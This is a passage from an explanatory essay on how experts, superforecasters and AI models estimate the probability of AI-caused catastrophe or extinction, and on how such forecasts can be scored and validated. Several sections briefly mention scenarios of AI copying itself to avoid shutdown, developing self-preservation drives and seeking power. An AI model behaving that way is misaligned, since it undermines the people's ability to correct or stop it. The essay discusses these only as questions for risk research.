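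Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency, because a story has to be detailed enough for someone outside the team to judge. This is risky because added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart should help, but someone would have to test this.

### Checking a model of something that has never happened

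Jackson and colleagues' paper came out of a workshop with 22 experts on AI, security and risk modelling, who considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model.

The workshop suggested some partial checks. An analyst can vary each input and see how much the answer changes, as Carlsmith did when he got estimates from 1% to 40%. If the answer barely changes, an error in that input matters little. The analyst can also check whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. A model could pass both tests and still be wrong, because the tests only show whether its results are stable.

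Experiments can test some of the steps individually. For example, researchers can give one group of novice hackers access to an AI system, withhold it from another, and compare the difference in success rates with the risk model's prediction. No similar experiment can test whether humanity would permanently lose power after a trillion-dollar disaster, the step to which Thorstad gave a probability of 0.5% and Kokotajlo gave 95%.

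Participants also favoured building several models with different structures. As in the nuclear case, a ranking of precautions may still be valid even if the models disagree about the size of the risk. However, a regulator needs an upper limit on the risk to show that a system is safe, and participants warned that models covering only some of the possible scenarios may in effect give a lower limit.

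The paper covers AI misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only part of the risk of losing control of AI. Security researchers have a shared catalogue of the steps hackers take, which modellers can use to build their trees. No equivalent exists for loss of control, the route that most concerns Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares.

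## Asking experts and forecasters

Thorstad and Kokotajlo had no data that could settle how likely AI is to defeat humanity, so they relied on judgment. Researchers have tried to improve such judgments by asking many people, giving them time and incentives to think, and combining their answers. The resulting estimates for AI still range from 0.12% to 25%, partly because the groups disagree and partly because the organisers asked about different events.

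### Collecting and combining the answers

In a survey, each person usually answers once, alone, while in the Delphi method the same people answer several times. After each round they see one another's answers and reasons without names, and can revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and the reasons can reveal that two people disagree only because they read a definition differently. A tournament adds teams, prizes and a scoring rule. The organisers of a panel question much the same people every few weeks or months, so they can see whether opinions are changing.

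The organisers then have to combine the answers into one. Suppose five forecasters say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The organisers could use the median, which is the middle answer, 5%. They could also use the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, they convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), take the fifth root of the product of the five odds, and convert the result back to a probability, which here is about 3.5%.

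| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The 50% becomes 99% | 5% | 23.0% | 8.2% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |

Most of the exercises below report medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect. The drawback is that a median doesn't reflect how high the estimates above it are. Everyone above the median, nearly half the group, could raise their estimates to 99% without changing it.

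### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about the results, the plan was for the two groups to reach agreement by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and could win prizes for good explanations.

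A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for events caused by AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
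| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered. Their median estimates differed 200-fold for extinction from AI by 2030 but only eightfold for extinction by 2100. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, suggests that, for 2100, the experts expected about 1 in 4 AI catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters about 1 in 6. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe at all. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks, even the superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

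Nobody can grade a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The best scorers gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This is weak evidence for the low figures, because the top fifth included only five AI experts, and the superforecasters outscored the experts by being better at predicting other superforecasters. The superforecasters were a small social group who had often discussed forecasts together.

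### How wording changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Respondents received one of three questions, assigned at random, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
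|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. Another question asked people to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was only 9%.

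Grace and colleagues mention a much larger effect in another study, in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers' estimates would shift as much, since those who had thought more about the risk gave higher numbers, but they say a smaller effect is possible.

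*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. We can't infer a probability of extinction from their answers, because one person might want to stop at a 1% risk and another only at 50%.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The broadest current figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe by 2050, and 5% by 2100. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round with 277 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy.

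The panel also gave estimates for two conditions. If AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, the median for 2050 is 1%. If it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the median is 5%. Were those the only two possibilities, a person with all three of these views would be giving rapid progress a 25% chance:

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which takes the median forecast of four leading models that each search the web and explain their answers. The median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AI forecasters now equal the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander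 (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on unusual ones.

The Outlook's main figures count only deaths. Its separate forecasts of harm from AI incidents also count illness and economic damage, so a threshold might be 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. This equates one death with $2.2 million of damage, and an event could meet the threshold without causing 100,000 deaths.

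*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, uses an even broader threshold. In it, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development. With practical precautions, five risks remained above 10%.

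The 18 risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. For example, an AI that helps somebody build a biological weapon could belong in two categories. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The study's threshold of a million deaths is also far below a global catastrophe, which would kill about 800 times as many people. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that a small change in the definitions could push a risk above or below 10%.

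The highest figure comes from a February 2026 survey of people attending a private meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not separate the two outcomes or specify AI as the cause. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment considerably more likely.

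| Group | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | the same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment by AI | 100 years | 5% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
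| Four AI models, 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Only the first two rows are estimates of something close to extinction. Even specialists mix these events up. When the Institute announced the Outlook, it wrote that Amodei put the chance of "human extinction" within a few decades at 25%, but his figure had no deadline and was not specifically for extinction.

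### Why discussion changed so few minds

The 2022 tournament gave participants four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed fatigue, since the two groups began talking only after months of work, and did so in written comment threads.

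The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. Eleven "concerned" experts began with a median of 25% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, began with a median of 0.10%. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median ended at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%, and many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion.

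The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, although a reader of the results noticed that the sceptics left out the point that opened the concerned group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

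The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. So most of these sceptics weren't confident that AI is safe, but they expected the worst outcomes to take centuries and thought that killing everyone would remain hard.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

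An invented example shows how evidence can change both sides' estimates and still leave them far apart. A concerned person who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 20% thinks the evaluator is 80% likely to report such a finding, and would raise their estimate to 22% if it did and lower it to 12% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.12% thinks the finding is 10% likely, and would raise their estimate to 0.75% with it and lower it to 0.05% without it. If the evaluator reports the finding, the sceptic's estimate rises about sixfold, but the gap between the two grows from 19.9 to about 21.3 percentage points. If the evaluator finds nothing, the gap shrinks to about 12 points.

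The Institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to general views about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of the animals that died out when humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader replied that the subject itself may explain this last difference, since anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory.

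Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the tournament, which is that people may look for evidence that supports what they already think when feedback that could embarrass them is decades away. Participants who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. In the smaller study, both groups said it would strongly affect their views if their own peers changed their minds.

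*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar division among 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Reading a short passage about AI risk made little difference to either view.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety research. Only 21% of the sample knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the 15% is about four people, and the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more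 reason to read about safety.

### Whether the field selects for worry

Critics say high estimates reflect who chooses to work on AI risk. Suppose 100 people study the arguments, and 50 settle on a risk of 1%, 40 on 5% and 10 on 30%. Their average estimate is 5.5%. If only the 10 with the highest estimates make AI safety their career, a survey of the field will give an average of 30%, whatever the true risk is.

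There is good evidence of such selection. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants for the 2023 study. Open Philanthropy funds work on AI risk, and the movement has long treated that risk as a priority. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers of the 2026 meeting invited people who already worked on existential risk, so the 25% median is best read as the view of that community.

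The 2026 panel drew on a wider range of experts. Its median probability for a global catastrophe by 2100 was 5%, less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI experts had given four years earlier. The samples and questions differ, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

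Selection can't so easily explain the results of the 2023 survey, whose respondents had published on AI in general. Only 15% of those contacted took part, though. If the other 85% would have given an average estimate of 2%, the mean for everyone contacted would fall from 16.2% to about 4%. But Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague and offered $50 so that people without a special interest would answer, and they found no sign of a large bias when they checked.

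Selection can also lower the figures. People who find AI frightening may decline to build it, leaving laboratories with staff who are less worried. In Field's survey, academics and people in industry were far more likely than safety researchers to say that others overstate catastrophic risks, and some of them earn their living from the technology. Selection doesn't show which group is right, but when an opinion helped bring people into a field, the number of them who hold it is weak evidence that it is true.

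### Whether respondents underrate fast change

The opposite worry is that people expect the world to go on much as before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

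Forecasts for mathematics moved earlier within about two years. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years, or until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The two groups were different and the second question also counted help, so changed opinions may explain only part of the shift.

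Underestimating the speed of AI is not the same as underestimating its danger, but the panel's conditional forecasts make it possible to estimate how much one affects the other. If the experts should have given rapid progress a 75% chance instead of 25%, the risk by 2050 would be

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 1% = 4%

That is twice their figure but still far below the safety leaders'. The superforecasters of 2022 would have raised their estimate by more. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace all human labour arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption, so faster progress would raise both groups' estimates without bringing them into agreement.

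The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. Experts' forecasts of faster progress don't show that they judge risk better, since experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### When averaging helps

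Averaging works when people make different mistakes. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and much of the error cancels. Mistakes that everyone shares remain. Suppose each of n forecasters has a typical error of size σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The typical error of their average is

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors of 100 forecasters are uncorrelated, averaging their forecasts reduces the error to a tenth of σ, the standard deviation of a single forecaster's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.71σ, about the same as averaging two independent forecasters. Asking 10,000 people instead of 100 would leave it at 0.71σ.

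Forecasts of human extinction from AI probably have highly correlated errors, because the forecasters read the same few arguments and none has seen a comparable event. The discussion in a Delphi study or a tournament can correct misunderstandings, but it can also spread one person's mistake to everyone else. The four AI models in the Outlook may be even less independent, because they were trained on much of the same text and can find the same human forecasts when they search the web. Their median could largely reflect what people have already written.

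Averaging doesn't help either when people fall into two groups. At the end of the 2023 study, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the other group's was 20%. The mean of the two is about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, but neither group believes either number. A median of all 22 people would depend on how many were recruited from each group. With equal groups, it would fall halfway between the highest sceptic's estimate and the lowest estimate in the other group. One extra recruit would have moved it to an estimate from whichever group that person joined.

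## Testing whether a forecaster can be trusted

The sceptics in the 2023 study put the risk at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%, and no average of those figures shows which group to believe. A track record would help, and someone who forecasts elections or interest rates can build one in a few years. For human extinction, the record has to come from other questions, so its value depends on how much those questions have in common with extinction.

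### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty, and a lower penalty is better. The Brier score counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

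| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | almost 0 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 10% chance and says so has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. Saying 5% raises it to 0.0925, and saying 20% raises it to 0.1.

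The Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. If an event happens, the Brier penalty is almost the same for a forecast of "1%" as for "1 in a million", while the log penalty is three times as large for "1 in a million". *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event whose true probability is 1 in 10. A forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 4, although most people would call zero the worse mistake. Under the log score, a forecast of zero brings an infinite penalty if the event happens.

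Neither rule works for extinction, because penalties can be calculated only if people survive. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If people are still alive in 2101, the log penalties are 0.105 and 0.001, so the lower forecast gets the smaller penalty even if the higher one was the better forecast. A rule that can be used only if people survive is also no longer proper, because forecasters always minimize their penalty by answering 0%, whatever they believe.

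Testing forecasters on past dates doesn't avoid this problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) imagines a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2040. If the traveller asked whether humanity had died out by 2035, the answer would have to be no, because the traveller is alive to ask.

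### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

We could instead test forecasters on rare events short of extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that this is hopeless too. In its thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a figure below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of the better average log score, or a trillion for the same chance of the better average Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tail risks.

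The number of questions needed is roughly

n = 2.71 × V / A²

where A is F's average advantage per question and V is the variance of the difference between their scores on one question, which measures luck. (The 2.71 is 1.645², from the bell curve, for a 95% chance.)

F and G differ only on the 1% of questions with a true probability below 1%. On those, F's expected log penalty is lower by 0.0025 on average, so over all questions A is 0.000025. Each forecaster's score has a variance of 0.25, and because they answer different questions, V is the sum of the two, or 0.5. Then

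n = 2.71 × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

This is about twenty times Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, because their version leaves out the constants. But most of those two billion questions are needed only to average out luck that a better test would avoid. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99% of them, so luck on those cancels exactly. V falls to about 0.000025, and n to about 108,000. If every question is also about an event with a true probability below 1%, V and A are both about 0.0025, and n is about 1,100.

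| Test | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, probabilities from 0% to 100% | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, probabilities from 0% to 100% | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The bell curve is a rough fit in the last row because only about five of the events would happen. An exact calculation for the log score gives about 1,400. The choice of scoring rule seemed to make a thousandfold difference, but it hardly matters once both forecasters answer the same questions.

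Telling two definite claims apart takes even fewer events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 events a 1% chance, another gives each a 1 in a million chance, and none of them happens. The second forecaster considered that outcome almost certain, while the first gave it a probability of 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The record therefore favours "1 in a million" by about 20 to 1. If just one of the 300 had happened, the record would have favoured "1%" by about 500 to 1.

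A scoring rule can detect exaggerated tail risks if there are enough comparable and independent questions, but AI risk lacks these. Asking each year whether AI has caused a global catastrophe would take 300 years to produce 300 answers. Asking about 300 countries in one year would be quicker, but a single disaster could settle all the questions at once, so they would not be independent. Comparability is even harder to establish. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if an excellent election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would treat the forecaster's record on elections as a reason to believe it.

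Earthquake forecasts are easier to test than forecasts of human extinction from AI, because researchers can divide them into thousands of small bins, each with a low probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates between 2,000 and 20,000 bins, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event, and recommends checking in advance whether the expected data could separate two forecasts. The same check would be useful for AI, if only to show when a test can't succeed. For example, favoring a forecast of 1 in a million over one of 1 in 100,000 at odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330,000 trials in which the event never happens.

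### Whether scoring rules reward high answers

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring pushes estimates up. They say the log score penalizes a forecast of zero so severely that a forecaster with a range of estimates should rationally report the higher end.

Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk of some disaster is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%. The median of these beliefs is 0.1%, and the mean is

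0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

The expected log penalty is 0.102 for reporting the mean, 0.145 for reporting the median and 0.252 for reporting the higher end. A proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean, as they acknowledge in a footnote to their essay. Here the mean is 2.09%, about twenty times the median. Reporting it isn't inflation, because it is the probability this person should use when deciding whether to buy insurance against the disaster.

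Prizes can distort the answers, but often in the other direction. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who wants to top a leaderboard may do better by gambling than by being calibrated (giving probabilities that match how often events occur). If a contest includes 50 independent events that each have a 1% chance, there is a 61% chance that none happens, in which case someone who gave each event nearly 0% will beat someone who honestly said 1%.

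### What the 2022 forecasts got right

The best available record comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants also answered short-term questions. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results, including the probabilities each group gave to the AI progress that later occurred.

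| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, those ratios would multiply to odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But one faster-than-expected trend probably explains all four results. Counted as a single question, they favour the experts by less than 3 to 1.

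The forecasters did not always underestimate change, since they were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a formula that predicts no change does very well on those. The same formula would put the risk of extinction at zero every year, and its good record on other questions is no reason to trust it on extinction.

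The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-range risk, which is the tournament's most important result for p(doom). The most accurate participants were about as worried about AI as the rest. This is a weak test, because 38 questions, several of them driven by the same trends, measure skill too imprecisely to reliably reveal a correlation. Still, the tournament gives no support for defending a low or high estimate by citing the skill of the people who gave it. More of its questions resolve in 2030.

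### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its long-range questions, avoids the wait for an outcome. The organisers divide good forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. Forecasters can then get feedback within days, even on a question about 2100.

Two teams that can't talk to each other could each be asked to predict the other's estimate of the number of sweets in a jar. If each team expects the other to look carefully and get close to the true number, its best strategy is to look carefully too. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that, with the right rules against collusion and lazy guessing, honest effort is the only stable strategy. The paper calls the method a "silver standard" and recommends trusting it only where it has been shown to work, for instance by predicting observable outcomes. It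 has done well in some such settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies.

The method works only if effort brings people closer to the truth. If the jar is opaque and last year's median is public, both teams can score well by repeating it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the tournament's published figures will influence later estimates in this way, so that estimates converge without anyone learning anything. When disagreement persists, someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 0.4% scores best by answering 0.4%.

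*Improving judgments of existential risk* partly addresses this by asking forecasters for both their own estimate and a prediction of the other team's. But the score still measures knowledge of other people's opinions. In the 2022 tournament, people who scored well on it gave lower estimates of extinction risk, whereas people who did well on the 38 resolved questions did not.

### Questions with earlier answers

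Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that should change a person's estimate. In the conditional trees method, interviewers ask people for their probability of extinction, ask which plausible earlier events would shift it substantially, and turn the answers into precise forecasting questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 such questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction by 2100 would be if the event did or didn't happen.

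A good question is about an event that is fairly likely and would also change people's minds. The Brier score, which penalizes inaccurate forecasts, gives a simple way to measure how good a question is. Suppose someone puts extinction at 1%. An event with a 10% chance would raise that to 5%, and its absence would lower it to 0.56%. Learning whether the event happens would reduce their expected penalty on the extinction question by 1.8% as much as learning whether extinction happens. For an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance that would raise their estimate to 50%, the figure is only 0.24%, because the event will almost certainly not happen.

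On the researchers' own measure, which is also a percentage of the maximum, the best questions scored as follows.

| Question | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement by 2030 | interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI by 2050, at a cost of over $5 million | interviews | 1.59% |
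| Success of an effort to align superintelligence | forecasting websites | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a strict conversation test | forecasting websites | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. McCaslin and colleagues warn that there were only eight raters and that the judgements were unusually hard to make. The superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while the experts also gave weight to whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI, so one list of questions may not serve both groups.

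Even the best question was only about 6% as informative as knowing the answer to the extinction question. This fits the 2023 study's finding that a top question would close about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The answers to these questions will show who predicted the early events well and whether people change their estimates as they said they would, but not whether raising an estimate from 1% to 5% was the right response.

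### AI forecasters and rare events

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance, compared with 20 points a year earlier.

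Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but a system that copies market prices can't do so on a question no market covers. The Metaculus comparison is harder to dismiss, because its human forecasts are new each season.

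Neither result is much evidence of skill at forecasting tail risks. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 comparison, all due to resolve within months. If their true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about three would be below 1%, and a bot that never went below 1% would score about the same as one that judged small risks perfectly. The Automated AI Risk Outlook cites the ForecastBench result as a reason to trust its forecasts of catastrophe, but that result would be much the same if all the models overestimated small risks tenfold.

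*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) provides some direct evidence about extremes. Language models were asked for a range of possible values instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In one test, which used weekly measles cases in US states between 1928 and 1962, more capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but worse at 20 weeks (−0.41). The more capable models detected the rapid growth early in an outbreak and raised the top of their range to follow it, but the outbreak then peaked and declined.

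The same happened in simulated epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation, but not in a series that grew in a straight line before it fell. When one model forecast prices in Brazil in the 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its forecasts still followed the trend. Its central estimates were about seven million times too high. Forecasting benchmarks use scores based on a single yes-or-no threshold, and those scores did not reveal the problem.

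Extinction is a yes-or-no question, so this finding applies to it only indirectly. But many forecasts of AI risk depend on whether AI's abilities will keep growing rapidly, and recent errors in predicting that growth have been in the other direction. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, which turned out to be too cautious. He also reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, which matters for anyone hoping to build conditional trees with them.

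AI removes one obstacle to testing, the cost of collecting forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, answering the 108,000 questions in the table above would cost about $860,000. Finding that many suitable questions is still difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to use Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires, in its experiments. Researchers can replay the same position thousands of times and count how often a rare disaster follows, so they could score a forecast of 1 in 1,000 against a measured frequency. They would still need a reason to think that a forecaster who can estimate the chance of a simulated empire collapsing can also estimate the risk from AI.

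## Reporting an estimate and deciding with it

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can check which forecasters were right. They can restrict it, pay for safety research or leave companies alone, and each choice makes sense only for some levels of risk. How reliable an estimate of p(doom) they need depends on the decision. They can use an unreliable estimate sensibly only if they know how unreliable it is.

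### Reasons a citizen can examine

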